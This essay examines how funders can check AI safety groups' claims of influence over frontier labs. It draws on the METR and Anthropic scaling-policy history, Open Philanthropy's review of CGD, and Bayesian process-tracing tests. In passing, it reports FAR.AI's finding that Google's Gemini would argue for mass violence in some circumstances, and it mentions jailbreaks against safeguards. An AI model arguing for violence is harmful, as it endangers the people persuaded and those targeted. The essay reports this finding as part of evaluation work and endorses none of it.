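# Checking whether AI safety organizations influenced frontier labs: lab staff testimony and document tracing

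## What an influence claim says and why it is hard to check

AI safety organizations study the risks of advanced AI and try to reduce them, usually with money from grants and donations. Few of them build AI models, so much of the good they hope to do depends on frontier labs, the companies that develop the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An organization can propose a test, comment on a draft policy or publish a criticism, and hope that a lab acts on it. The organization (the grantee) makes an influence claim when it tells its funders that its work changed what a lab wrote, decided or did. Funders can check the claim in two main ways, by asking current or former lab employees (lab-side testimony) or by following the proposal through the lab's dated texts (document tracing).

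GovAI, a London research organization that works on AI governance, is a typical case. In the director's note to GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), Ben Garfinkel wrote that its researchers had received more and more requests for expert input, some of them from AI companies "crafting their safety and security policies". A later passage describes advising labs on their safety frameworks as a focus of the year and mentions feedback on those frameworks. Neither passage names a lab or a sentence in any lab's policy that changed as a result. Substantial money is at stake, since GovAI spent $11.9 million in 2025, almost twice what it spent in 2024. Its donors included Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) and Longview Philanthropy.

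METR is a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do and how far their developers can control them. In a 2023 text on its website, Giving What We Can, which recommends charities to donors, counts METR's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic among the "positive indicators" of the nonprofit's cost-effectiveness. METR itself now goes further, writing that it prototyped an approach in which developers scale up their safeguards as measured capabilities rise, and that many developers "have since adopted policies built on this idea".

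### The documents in question

Most influence claims about labs concern two kinds of document. The first is the safety framework, a lab's published policy on testing for severe risks and responding to them. It typically sets capability thresholds, such as the ability to help a novice make a biological weapon, and lists the safeguards the lab will apply once a model reaches one. According to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), at least 12 companies had such a framework by late 2025, and the number had more than doubled within the year.

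A system card, or model card, is the report that a lab publishes with a model, describing the model's tests and safeguards. California's SB 53, a 2025 law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to summarize their catastrophic risk assessments for each new frontier model and state how involved outside evaluators were. They may do this in a system card.

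### Five links

An influence claim sounds like one statement, but it contains at least five, and each can fail while the ones before it hold.

| Link | What has to be true | Evidence that would bear on it |
|---|---|---|
| Receipt | The idea reached people at the lab | An email, a meeting, comments on a draft |
| Consideration | People with a say in the decision discussed it | Internal notes, an employee's account |
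| Adoption | The idea appeared in the lab's published policy or its actual practice | Policy versions, system cards |
| Counterfactual | Without the grantee, the lab would not have done this, or not at that time | Earlier plans, the conduct of similar labs, the timing of laws |
| Safety effect | The change made the lab's conduct or models safer | Test results, incidents, outside audits |

Adoption can mean that a lab put a recommendation in its written policy or that it acted on the recommendation, and a funder should ask which one a grantee means. A lab can promise outside testing in its framework and then run the tests late or give the testers too little access. *The Question of Interest Group Influence* (Dür and De Bièvre, 2008) makes the same distinction for governments, between the official position authorities take and how they carry it out.

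The Giving What We Can page on METR shows how easily evidence for one link can be mistaken for evidence for another. METR's partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic gave it early access to GPT-4 and Claude. A lab that lets outsiders test a model will presumably hear what they found, so the partnerships also support receipt. Giving What We Can fairly called them a proof of concept for testing models before release, but it listed them among indicators of cost-effectiveness, which depends on how much a donation improves safety. The partnerships alone don't establish consideration, adoption or the counterfactual, which a claim of cost-effectiveness also requires.

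As an invented example, suppose a funder is certain of receipt and gives each of the four later links a 70% chance of holding if the one before it holds. The chance that the whole claim is true is then 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%.

METR has the same habit as the charity recommender. In its current appeal to donors, *Why donate?*, it presents a pilot assessment of risks inside AI companies and points out that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated. Getting them to participate is an achievement, since nobody can assess a lab's internal use of AI without the lab's cooperation, but it is again an achievement of access.

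### How far the public record goes for METR

Public documents give a funder stronger evidence for METR's claim that labs adopted its idea. Anthropic (2023) published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. In the introduction it described its commitments as "in the spirit of" a framework that Paul Christiano and ARC Evals (METR's earlier name) were developing, and it thanked ARC Evals for "substantial advice and collaboration". The policy itself shows adoption, and few grantees can also point to a dated text in which the lab confirms that it received and considered their idea.

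But in the same sentence Anthropic also cited emerging government proposals in the UK, the EU and the US. It added that its measures for its models at the time overlapped substantially with voluntary commitments that it and other companies had made at the White House that July. A funder cannot tell from this whether Anthropic, without ARC Evals, would have published a similar policy six months later, a weaker one, or none.

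The wider claim about "many AI developers" has more rival explanations. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) itself records that sixteen companies agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish such policies. A commentator on the forum LessWrong considered Anthropic's policy a likely catalyst for other labs' policies (*Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*). SB 53 now requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), five labs published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European compliance deadlines approached.

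But some of these explanations are compatible with METR's. Holden Karnofsky, now at Anthropic, worked with METR in 2023 to develop and pitch the idea. He recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that one aim was to create a testbed for practices that could later inform regulation. California's legislators noted in SB 53 that major developers had already made such frameworks an industry best practice. The law may therefore be both a rival explanation for a framework that a lab published in 2026 and an indirect result of METR's 2023 proposal. How much credit METR deserves depends on whether a funder counts indirect influence through another lab or a legislature.

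Karnofsky gives the most detailed insider account of the policy's effect on safety, and it is mixed. Karnofsky believes that Anthropic made its models more resistant to jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) in certain dangerous uses than it would have without something very like the policy, but is unsure whether that was worth all the effort. The policy also spurred work on information security, though perhaps to the detriment of duller and more general protections. And the prospect of having to pause development created pressure inside the company to judge that its models lacked the relevant capabilities. This account covers the policy's effects on Anthropic, which are a separate matter from METR's share in the policy.

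The Future of Life Institute judges labs' frameworks less favourably. It says they have "weak teeth" and sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits and clear authority over decisions. So a grantee can be right that labs adopted its idea, even if the adoption did little to improve safety.

A lab can also drop a commitment after adopting it. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, so the 2023 text is long out of date. Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, says its biggest change was the move away from implied unilateral commitments to pause development when risks are too high. A grantee that reported the 2023 commitments as its success would have to say which are still in force.

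### Why funders see so little

The METR case is unusually well documented. Funders usually have much less evidence, mainly because labs make their decisions in private. A framework shows what a lab decided, but the drafts, objections and discarded options stay inside the company. The new laws make this process only slightly more visible. SB 53 requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but the justification need not mention who suggested the change. Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security.

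The grantee usually writes the information that the funder does receive, and it wants the next grant. This can bias its account even if it is honest. An organization that sent a lab ten recommendations and later finds three of them in the lab's policy knows much more about its own effort than about anyone else's. Sometimes it knows more than it is allowed to disclose, because its dealings with the lab are confidential. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes internal rules that cover lab relationships and policy work.

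An intermediary that repeats an influence claim has not necessarily checked it. Giving What We Can's *GovAI* page tells donors that GovAI "reports" having assisted decision-makers in government, industry and civil society. It also says openly that Giving What We Can has no further information on GovAI's cost-effectiveness. A donor who reads both this page and GovAI's annual report still has only GovAI's own account of its influence.

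Most of the people who could settle an influence claim work for the lab or have close ties to it, and Karnofsky is again an example. METR's *Holden Karnofsky* page says Karnofsky was an unpaid adviser to METR and co-founded and led Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work. It also discloses that Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. Few people are better placed to know how METR's idea entered Anthropic's policy, but Karnofsky has unusually close ties to every party involved.

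### Three ways to measure influence

Political scientists who study lobbying have faced the same problem for decades. Dür (2008), in *Measuring Interest Group Influence in the EU*, treats influence as a causal relation between what an actor wants and what happens, and explains why that relation is hard to observe. Groups work through several channels, from private lobbying to public campaigns and the selection of decision-makers. They also act at different stages, and a group that shaped a proposal early may have no reason to lobby later. A group may also spend all its effort preventing a worse outcome. All three difficulties apply to labs. For example, if a grantee persuaded a lab not to weaken a commitment, the text would be the same before and after.

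Dür then compares three methods, which correspond roughly to the checks open to a funder.

Process tracing tries to find the steps by which a cause produced its effect. For a lab, that means establishing when the grantee made its proposal, who at the lab saw it, how they responded and when the policy changed. Dür's example is a study by Maria Green Cowles, who argued that the European Round Table of Industrialists, a business group, influenced the Single European Act of the 1980s. Her evidence was the group's access to leading politicians, the presence of its ideas in their decisions and the match in timing. The method lets a researcher examine rival explanations one by one. Its main weakness is that some steps leave no accessible record, especially when lobbying takes place in private, and a strict researcher may then conclude that nothing happened. Dür therefore expects process tracing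 to underestimate influence. Researchers also have no agreed standard for calling a group influential. In one study, an oil industry forum got its way on a pollution compensation fund that it had vehemently opposed, but the researcher still judged it not particularly influential because it had affected only technical questions. A researcher could reach the same judgment about a grantee whose only success was getting a testing clause reworded.

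The attributed influence method consists of asking the group itself, its peers or informed observers who was influential. Testimony from lab staff is the counterpart here. The method is simple, and respondents can take every channel into account, including ones that left no documents. But the answers measure perceptions of influence, which may differ from actual influence. Groups may inflate their role to impress members or play it down to avoid provoking opponents. On EU trade policy, nongovernmental organizations and business lobbyists each complained that the other side had the influence. Interviews are also used for process tracing, so the wording of a question matters. Asking a lab employee what happened to a proposal after a certain meeting can establish a step in a timeline, whereas asking whether a group was influential produces an attribution.

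With preference attainment, the researcher compares what a group wanted with what it got. For labs, this means comparing texts: the grantee's recommendation, the old policy and the new one. Gerald Schneider and Konstantin Baltz applied a version of it to 15 legislative proposals from the European Commission. Their measure can be written as

influence = |g − a| − |g − b|,

where g is the group's ideal position, a is the government's initial position and b is its final one. To take an invented example, suppose a grantee wants outside testing at strictness 9 on a ten-point scale, and a lab moves from 3 to 6. The distance shrinks from 6 to 3, and the grantee scores 3.

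The method can detect secret influence because the result still shows in the text. Its main weakness is that it cannot easily rule out other causes. If the lab had moved from 3 to 6 to comply with a new law, the grantee would score the same 3 even if it had done nothing. Dür therefore expects this method to overestimate influence.

Because the two errors run in opposite directions, Dür recommends combining methods, and cites a procedure that compares a group's view of its own influence with the views of other key players and the researcher's own analysis. Dür also admits that it is hard to know what to conclude when the methods disagree. If a funder's text comparison supports the grantee's claim but the lab's employees say they had already planned the change, the funder needs some way to judge how much more probable each piece of evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

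## How funders have checked influence claims so far

In February 2016 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) recommended a $3 million grant to the Center for Global Development (CGD), a Washington think tank that works on rich countries' policies towards the global poor. CGD publishes a list of policy changes it claims credit for, and Open Philanthropy looked into some of them before deciding on the grant. Open Philanthropy's *Center for Global Development — General Support 2016* sets out the results case by case. A funder faces the same problem when an organization claims to have influenced an AI lab.

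### The five cases

Open Philanthropy's staff believed that a think tank's overall effect usually comes from a few large successes, so they looked for those. From the Center for Global Development's (CGD's) own list, they picked the four cases with the greatest apparent humanitarian benefit and the clearest claim to influence. They added a more recent case, Power Africa, a US initiative to extend electricity in sub-Saharan Africa. For each case, they asked to what extent CGD had caused the decision and how much good it had done.

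| Claimed success | CGD's influence on the decision | Benefit of the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Ending a rice price bubble, 2008 | Clear influence on the US decision to let Japan re-export stockpiled rice | Uncertain, perhaps $1 billion for consumers, with proportional losses for producers |
| Nigerian debt relief | Deal unlikely at that time without CGD | Around $1 billion for Nigeria |
| A $1.5 billion donor promise to buy a pneumococcal vaccine | CGD designed the scheme, which would probably not have happened without it | Unclear whether it justified the cost |
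| African Development Bank's shift to infrastructure | Plausible, but the funder could not verify it | Unknown |
| Power Africa | A meaningful role | Uncertain, partly because agencies might not spend the money as pledged |

Open Philanthropy was generally surer of CGD's influence than of the good that came of it. In the rice case, for example, CGD reported that world prices fell by 25% in the two weeks after news of the American approval, but Open Philanthropy thought the announcement had at most shortened the period of extreme prices by a few weeks. In a rough calculation, it multiplied two weeks of world production (20 million tons, or 4% of the annual 500 million) by a price difference of $150 a ton to get $3 billion. Because very little rice trades on world markets, consumers probably bought much less than 20 million tons at the high price, so Open Philanthropy settled on roughly $1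 billion.

For Nigeria, CGD's headline figure was a $30 billion reduction in debt. Open Philanthropy didn't count this as the benefit, because Nigeria had been paying only about $1 billion a year on those loans and paid $12 billion to clear them. Instead, it counted the extra lending and foreign investment that followed, about $6 billion to $7 billion a year, and valued them at 5% of face value. It then assumed that Nigeria would have reached a similar deal five years later without CGD, which put the benefit at about $1.5 billion. In a footnote, Open Philanthropy called the five years hypothetical and the 5% arbitrary. With a one-year delay, the same method gives $0.3 billion. An estimate of a grantee's influence on a lab would be just as sensitive to the assumed delay.

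Open Philanthropy concluded from these cases that at least one or two of CGD's initiatives had probably produced a few billion dollars of value for people in low-income countries. In its review, it put CGD's value to the global poor at "at least 10 times" its spending, which it called a rough lower bound rather than an accurate estimate. CGD had spent about $150 million in its 15 years, so the Nigerian estimate alone would reach the $1.5 billion this implies.

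The bound is less certain than it looks. The Nigerian calculation credits CGD with the whole value of an earlier deal, although CGD says it worked with Nigeria's finance minister on the effort. Because Open Philanthropy chose the clearest claims on the list, a good result for them is weak evidence that the others are reliable. This selection matters a lot to a funder deciding whether to believe the next claim, but less to one who only wants to know whether the total was large, which was the question here.

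### The African Development Bank

This case most resembles a claim about a lab's safety framework. In August 2006, CGD published a report by Dennis de Tray and Todd Moss that urged the bank to concentrate on infrastructure. The bank's later strategy documents describe such a shift, and its infrastructure investment rose by low billions of dollars a year. The bank's president said that the paper was influential, and Open Philanthropy had seen no evidence of other organizations making similar arguments around that time. But Open Philanthropy wrote that "we couldn't verify it independently" and called a significant influence only plausible.

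That verdict seems right. The strategy documents and spending show that the bank did what the report recommended, but they would look the same if the bank's managers had already favoured infrastructure and welcomed a report that agreed with them. No other organization produced a similar report, but the bank's own staff or member governments could still have pressed for the change.

The remaining evidence is the word of the bank's president, Donald Kaberuka. He was well placed to know why the bank changed course, but he had since joined CGD's board. Open Philanthropy mentions this only in a footnote, which also quotes CGD's account of how well he received the report. His testimony may still be true, but the most important witness was no longer independent of the organization making the claim. Internal papers from before August 2006, or the recollections of bank staff with no connection to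 CGD, could have helped settle whether the claim was true.

### Where the evidence came from

The review lists ten sources. Six are pages on CGD's website, including the list of successes under examination. Three are an email and the records of two conversations, with Todd Moss and Ben Leo, who both worked at CGD at some point. The tenth is a White House fact sheet on Power Africa. Moss had co-written the report on the African Development Bank and led CGD's work on Nigerian debt, so one of the review's main informants was also one of the main people whose influence it was checking. The list includes nobody from the African Development Bank, the World Bank or the Nigerian government.

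The list probably leaves out some of what Open Philanthropy's staff read, since they refer to the bank's strategy documents and to critics of the vaccine scheme, and neither is listed. But a reader who wants to retrace how the staff judged CGD's influence has mostly CGD's account to work from. For Power Africa, the evidence that the White House adopted some of CGD's ideas is what Moss and Leo told Open Philanthropy.

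CGD's staff also reviewed the page before publication. This is a sensible way to catch errors, and Open Philanthropy still published its doubts about all five cases. The review may have softened the wording, but outsiders cannot tell. According to Coefficient Giving's *Public Frequently Asked Questions Institutions*, the funder now typically doesn't show grantees what it writes about a grant before publishing it, though they can ask to see a draft.

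### The follow-up case studies

Open Philanthropy had planned a more thorough review of the Center for Global Development (CGD) after two and a half years. But when it gave CGD another $3 million in June 2019, it relied largely on its earlier decision because it thought three years was too short to judge an organization that depends on rare successes. In *Center for Global Development — General Support (2019)*, it promised a fuller evaluation about two years later.

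In October 2019 it recommended a further $100,000 for CGD to study its own past influence. Good Ventures' *Center for Global Development — Impact Evaluation Case Studies* says the studies would cover policy victories and also ideas that had not yet led to anything, which the 2016 review had left out. The Hewlett Foundation's *Center for Global Development* says that the foundation, another of CGD's donors, gave the same amount that month for an external evaluation.

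*Ideas to Action* (Soskis 2022) presents the results. Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, led the work and wrote one of the five studies. Emily Huie, Cordelia Kenney, Hannah Postel and James Ladi Williams wrote the others. All five writers were outside consultants to CGD. CGD chose the cases, and its executive vice president oversaw the project. Each study drew on published literature, CGD's internal documents and 10 to 20 interviews with people involved. The interviewees included CGD researchers, former CGD staff and outsiders. Among the people CGD thanked for feedback were Alexander Berger and Otis Reid of Open Philanthropy, and Sarah Lucas, who had managed Hewlett's grants to CGD. Berger had also been the investigator for the grant that paid for the studies.

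The evidence was much broader than in 2016, but the commissioning was less independent. The evaluation did examine what would have happened without CGD. CGD's claim was relatively strong for a set of international principles on identity systems, because nobody else was attempting anything similar. It was weaker for CGD's work on HIV/AIDS spending, where at least eight other organizations were active and most interviewees doubted that anyone could give CGD sole credit. Even people who made strong causal claims often added that a similar change might have come later without CGD.

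Soskis also noticed that interviewees who would not draw a clear causal line were still confident that CGD had been influential. Soskis considered whether this was "evaluative politesse", a reluctance to tell a respected organization that its work had made no difference, but thought it more likely that people in the field were comfortable with unclear causes. It is impossible to tell from the interviews alone which explanation is right, and a funder who calls a lab employee about a well-liked nonprofit would have the same difficulty.

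None of the five studies covered a case from the 2016 review, so the question about the African Development Bank remained unanswered. In a response in Soskis's volume, Berger and Reid acknowledged that without such detailed studies, Open Philanthropy had been less able to attribute policy changes to CGD. They still called case studies the best tool they knew of for judging influence on policy, but granted that case studies do not show what would have happened otherwise.

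### What AI safety funders say they do

The main AI safety funders' published process descriptions show whom the funders ask, but none mentions asking a lab's staff whether a grantee changed anything at the lab.

The investigations and follow-ups described in Coefficient Giving's *Grantmaking Process* draw their information from the grantee. An investigation usually lasts one to three months and takes about 20 hours of the potential grantee's time. The investigator asks the organization about its plans and the case for their impact. After the grant, Coefficient Giving requires no formal written report by default. The investigator commonly checks in every six months, by telephone or with a form, and looks more closely at progress if the grant comes up for renewal.

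Coefficient Giving also supports work aimed directly at labs. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists "frontier company policy" among its subjects, with outside audits and rules for scaling up models as examples. It names the applicant's track record as a criterion and says outside advisors may help review applications. It doesn't say whether those advisors could include lab employees.

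Earlier guidance shows that the funder does sometimes consult people other than the applicant. Levine (2019), in *Questions We Ask Ourselves Before Making a Grant*, recommends asking organizations that would use a grantee's services whether they would rather have the money themselves, which gives them a reason not to be polite. Levine also says that investigators write out the argument that a grant will achieve nothing, and that the funder tracks their predictions internally and uses them in renewal decisions. The funder could check a prediction such as "one lab will adopt this test within a year", but the result would not show why the lab adopted it.

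Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, investigates the track record of the kind of work a grant would support and asks what would happen if it did not recommend the grant. The second question concerns the effect of the money, not the grantee's past influence. Longview's *Grantmaking* says that its reports to donors include quantitative predictions and the best case against each grant. Most of this material is private. Longview's Frontier AI Fund supported 18 organizations in its first nine months, and Longview offers the fund's first report to people considering a donation of more than $100,000 (Longview Philanthropy, *Frontier AI Fund*). Longview may therefore check influence claims in ways that outsiders cannot see.

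Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, explains in *How we think about charity evaluation* that its researchers interview experts, make forecasts and build a case for each grant, which internal and external reviewers then challenge. For organizations that work on government policy, its *Evidence-based policy report* (2022) uses selected case studies as a proxy for overall impact, much as Open Philanthropy did with CGD.

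Founders Pledge has also published a claim that an AI safety organization influenced a lab. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organization, tested whether models would try to persuade users of harmful views, and found that Google's Gemini would argue for mass violence in some circumstances. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) reports that after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own manipulation evaluations and cut Gemini's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The report uses this claim to support a $500,000 grant but doesn't describe how anyone checked it.

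Parts of the claim would be fairly easy to check. Someone could run the same test on the older and newer models, if both are still available, to see whether compliance fell. It is harder to establish whether Google acted because of FAR.AI, since the post's only evidence is the order of events. According to the post, Google is the only major lab whose safety framework tracks manipulation as a formal capability, so it may have had its own plans in this area, though outside findings like FAR.AI's may have shaped them.

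The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) distributes money mainly from the investor Jaan Tallinn and expected to give $20 million to $40 million in 2026, some of it for causes other than AI. It relies on panels of recommenders. In an earlier round, recommenders and funders estimated numerically how much good additional money would do at each organization, and SFF derived its grant figures from those estimates. For 2026, SFF reserves the right to show applications to anyone it enlists as an evaluator. Those evaluators could include lab staff, but SFF does not describe any practice of asking them.

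The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes smaller grants for work on catastrophic risks, assigns each application to one investigator, who scores it from −5 to +5. Other fund managers may add scores, and the average must pass a threshold, which was 2.9 when the fund described the system. ARM Fund's *Our grantmaking process* describes a nearly identical procedure at another AI risk fund. Neither description of the scoring mentions lab employees.

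These omissions are weak evidence about what funders do in private. A grant investigator who knows people at Anthropic or Google DeepMind may well ask them informally about an applicant. But if so, outsiders can't see what the investigator asked or how close the respondent was to the lab's decision.

### The dispute over informal judgment

In 2025 the head of an American AI policy advocacy group published a long criticism of how these funders choose grants. Open Philanthropy, Longview, SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund had all declined to support the group, which then closed, so the critic had a personal stake. The critic argued that funders judge grants by impression, that they publish broad criteria without weights or benchmarks, and that rejected applicants cannot learn where they fell short.

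Some of the examples concern influence directly. By the critic's account, Open Philanthropy judged the group's counterfactual impact too low and its lobbying record too weak, but did not say how it had assessed either. Some SFF recommenders thought other organizations had done more to change policy, but did not say which changes they meant. Another recommender relied on the opinion of people in Washington.

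The critic proposed written scoring rubrics. In an earlier job, the critic had helped American counties score homelessness programmes, which earned points for measurable results such as providing as many apartments as they had promised. Under the proposal, funders could overrule a score but would have to write down why. The critic argued that this would make grantmakers less likely to favour work that resembles their own, which is usually research. Personal ties are also a concern. Coefficient Giving acknowledges in its conflict-of-interest policy that many of its team members have close ties to organizations that benefit from its grants.

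Several grantmakers answered the critic. One manager at the Long-Term Future Fund said that no functional fund had formal criteria. This is wrong, since the critic could point to several foundations that publish theirs. Another manager had once favoured comparing grants by "micro-dooms", one-in-a-million reductions in the chance of catastrophe, but had come to think that such estimates were too hard to get right and that qualitative best guesses would have to suffice. Founders Pledge also considers it practically impossible to make meaningful cost-effectiveness estimates for existential risk.

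Another grantmaker worried that applicants would game the scores. For example, if a funder counted meetings with congressional staff, advocates would arrange more meetings of less value. The critic replied that a rubric can also score the quality of the meetings. But the worry seems justified for influence on labs, because if a funder awarded points for every recommendation a lab adopts, grantees would score highest by recommending what the lab already planned to do.

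There are also positive arguments for relying on judgment. Levine argues that grantees usually know their work better than the funder does, and that many good grants consist of finding an excellent person and giving them unrestricted money. Responding to the CGD studies, Berger and Reid add that counting outputs is of little use when success is rare and unpredictable, because each policy change has its own history that someone has to investigate in detail.

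Scores would not replace that investigation. SFF and the Long-Term Future Fund already use numbers, but the numbers record an evaluator's overall judgment, not the evidence and reasoning behind it. An influence claim needs a written account of what the grantee said it had changed, whom the funder asked and what the funder could not confirm. Open Philanthropy's review of CGD had no rubric and relied heavily on the grantee's own word, but readers can see this because Open Philanthropy published its reasons, its sources and the claim it had failed to verify.

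## How to weigh evidence for an influence claim

Open Philanthropy judged it plausible that the Center for Global Development had significantly influenced the African Development Bank, but "plausible" could mean a 30% chance or an 80% chance. Some evaluators of development programmes now put numbers on the evidence for claims like this. For each piece of evidence, they estimate how likely they would be to find it if the claim were true and how likely if the claim were false.

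Evaluators cannot simply use a control group to test an influence claim. In *Taking a more rigorous approach to evaluation* (2017), an interview published by the International Institute for Environment and Development, the evaluation researcher Barbara Befani explains that nobody can find a second policy process identical to the real one except that the organization stayed out of it. Similarly, nobody can compare Anthropic with an identical lab that never heard from METR.

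### From a vague claim to a testable one

The claim "We influenced the lab's safety policy" is almost impossible to refute, because nearly any contact has some effect on someone. Befani (2021), in *Credible Explanations of Development Outcomes*, makes the same criticism of statements such as "the programme had benefits", and shows how evaluators made several such claims more specific. One claim was that a toolkit for cities in crisis had influenced the municipality of Amman. The evaluators narrowed this to an influence on the city's resilience strategy, but then noticed that the toolkit had come out a month after the strategy, so they asked further. They learned that an aid organization had used a draft of the toolkit to design interviews, which led to a brief of recommendations that the city incorporated into its strategy. The revised claim named documents that the evaluators could compare.

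An influence claim should name the lab, the change, the date and how the influence reached the lab, and say what would have happened without it. In a hypothetical case, a grantee emails a lab's policy team in March and proposes that outsiders get at least two weeks to test each new model. The team puts this into a draft, and the lab publishes it in its safety framework in June. Without the email, the framework would have set no minimum testing time.

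In the World Bank guide *Process-Tracing Methods in Program Evaluation*, Beach and Raimondo (2025) tell evaluators to ask what observable traces each action in an account of influence might have left. A funder should also ask what traces the rival explanations might have left.

| Explanation for the two-week minimum | What it would probably leave behind |
|---|---|
| The grantee's email | The minimum in drafts written after the email but not before; a reply or internal comment about the proposal |
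| A new law | A legal deadline close to June; comments from the lab's lawyers; similar changes at other labs that the law covers |
| A competitor | An earlier policy at the competitor with a similar minimum; an internal comparison of the two policies |
| The lab's own staff | A plan or draft from before March that already contains a minimum |

The political scientist Andrew Bennett warns in *Process Tracing for Program Evaluation* that researchers often investigate their favoured explanation in depth and give the others only a cursory look. They then overlook that the same evidence may fit another explanation equally well.

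The explanations may also overlap. Evaluators at the consultancy Itad had to rewrite a hypothesis because it treated two possible influences on an investment decision as alternatives when both could have been real, according to Itad's *Bayesian confidence updating 3 lessons from applying this technique*. Bennett says that, formally, the explanations must exclude one another and cover every possibility. A detective with suspects A and B would therefore consider A alone, B alone, both and neither. Befani instead compares each claim with its own negation and allows several claims to be true at once.

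Befani's version is easier to use, but a funder must consider carefully what the negation includes. The invented claim is false if the lab never read the email. It is also false if the policy team read the email, liked it and copied its wording, but would have added a two-week minimum in June anyway. In the second case, the lab's records would look almost the same as if the claim were true. Evidence about the lab's plans before March is therefore more useful than further proof that the email arrived.

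### The four tests

Process tracing sorts evidence into four tests according to its probability if the claim is true and its probability if the claim is false. The likelihood ratio is the first probability divided by the second. Evidence with a ratio of 1 makes the claim neither more nor less likely. The probabilities in this table are invented.

| Test | Probability of finding the evidence if the claim is true | Probability if the claim is false | Likelihood ratio if found | Likelihood ratio if missing |
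|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straw in the wind | 60% | 40% | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Hoop | 95% | 50% | 1.9 | 0.10 |
| Smoking gun | 30% | 1% | 30 | 0.71 |
| Doubly decisive | 95% | 1% | 95 | 0.05 |

A straw in the wind is evidence that makes a claim somewhat more or less likely but doesn't settle it. In the invented example, someone from the lab's policy team might have attended the grantee's workshop on testing. Their attendance is a little more likely if the claim is true, but lab employees attend many workshops.

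An influence claim must pass a hoop test to survive, but false claims often pass too. Suppose the claim is that a grantee's email led a lab to adopt a minimum requirement. The claim fails if the lab had already written that requirement into its draft when the email arrived. It survives if the email came first, although that timing doesn't rule out other explanations for the lab's decision.

Smoking-gun evidence, such as a comment in the lab's draft that credits the grantee for the two-week figure, strongly supports the claim. Few people write such comments, so not finding one is only weak evidence against the claim.

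Doubly decisive evidence is informative whether or not it turns up. A complete drafting history could provide it, though funders will rarely see one. The history would probably show the figure being added just after the email if the claim were true, and very probably wouldn't if the claim were false.

Befani and Bennett both point out that these tests are regions on a continuous scale. An investigator's access to the record can move a piece of evidence from one region to another. *Qualitative Methods* advises evaluators who fail to find an expected trace to ask whether they had full access to the record and whether their sources were hiding something. For example, an internal email might be a hoop test for an investigator who can search the lab's servers. But a funder who depends on leaks might have only a 5% chance of seeing the email even if it exists, so not seeing it is almost no evidence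 that it doesn't exist.

### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule states how far evidence should move a belief. It is simplest in terms of odds, where a probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

or, with C for the claim and E for the evidence,

P(C | E) / P(not C | E) = [P(C) / P(not C)] × [P(E | C) / P(E | not C)].

Suppose a funder gives the two-week claim a 20% chance before investigating. A former lab employee with no ties to the grantee then says that the email prompted the change. The funder thinks there is a 60% chance the employee would say this if the claim were true and a 10% chance if it were false, which gives a likelihood ratio of 6. The odds rise from 1:4 to 6:4, a probability of 60%.

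Next, the funder learns that the lab published its framework a week before a legal deadline. This is consistent with the claim, since a lab can both take a grantee's advice and meet a deadline. But if the funder judges this timing 40% likely if the claim is true and 80% likely if it is false, the likelihood ratio is 0.5 and the claim's probability falls from 60% to about 43%. Bennett describes it as one of the method's counterintuitive lessons that evidence can be consistent with an explanation and still make it less likely.

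Evidence can be improbable under a claim and still support it strongly, because what matters is the ratio of the evidence's probability if the claim is true to its probability if the claim is false. In Amman, the evaluators found about 650 words of the recommendations brief in the city's strategy, almost all of them apparently copied. Befani put the probability of so much copying at 1 in 100 if the brief had influenced the strategy and 1 in 100,000 if it had not. The ratio is 1,000, which would raise a 50% prior probability of influence to 99.9%. This assumes that the two texts had no common source, and the evaluators could think of none.

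People tend to underrate evidence like this. In an experiment that Befani describes, participants chose one of two bags without knowing which was which. One bag held 700 red balls and 300 blue, and the other held 300 red and 700 blue. Participants who drew eight red balls and four blue put the chance that they had the mostly red bag at 0.7 on average, but the correct answer is 0.97.

The prior is harder to choose. Befani suggests 0.5 for an evaluator who wants the evidence alone to determine the conclusion. Bennett suggests giving all the candidate explanations equal priors, or trying several priors to see whether the conclusion changes. For influence claims, 0.5 seems high. A grantee picks its best stories for its annual report, but it also has an incentive to exaggerate them. A funder who has checked earlier claims and found that one in five held up should start from 0.2.

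A high posterior doesn't measure the size of the influence. *Process Tracing and Contribution Analysis* (2014) describes the method as a shift from "assessing impact" to "assessing confidence". A grantee with a 95% chance of having contributed to a policy may deserve only a small share of the credit.

### Contribution tracing and unwelcome admissions

*Process tracing and Bayesian updating for impact evaluation* (Befani and Stedman-Bryce, 2017) applies this arithmetic to a campaign for universal health care in Ghana. In this approach, called contribution tracing, evaluators state a precise claim about what an organization contributed, look for evidence that would clearly strengthen or weaken it, and calculate how confident they should be in it.

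The Ghana study reworked Stedman-Bryce's 2013 evaluation of the campaign, which Punton and Welle discuss in *Straws-in-the-wind, Hoops and Smoking Guns* as an early use of process tracing to assess Oxfam's contribution. Befani recalls reworking the finished evaluation to see what a Bayesian version would look like. But someone who already knows what the evidence shows will find it hard to judge how surprising it should have been. A funder can avoid this problem by writing down the probabilities before calling anyone at the lab.

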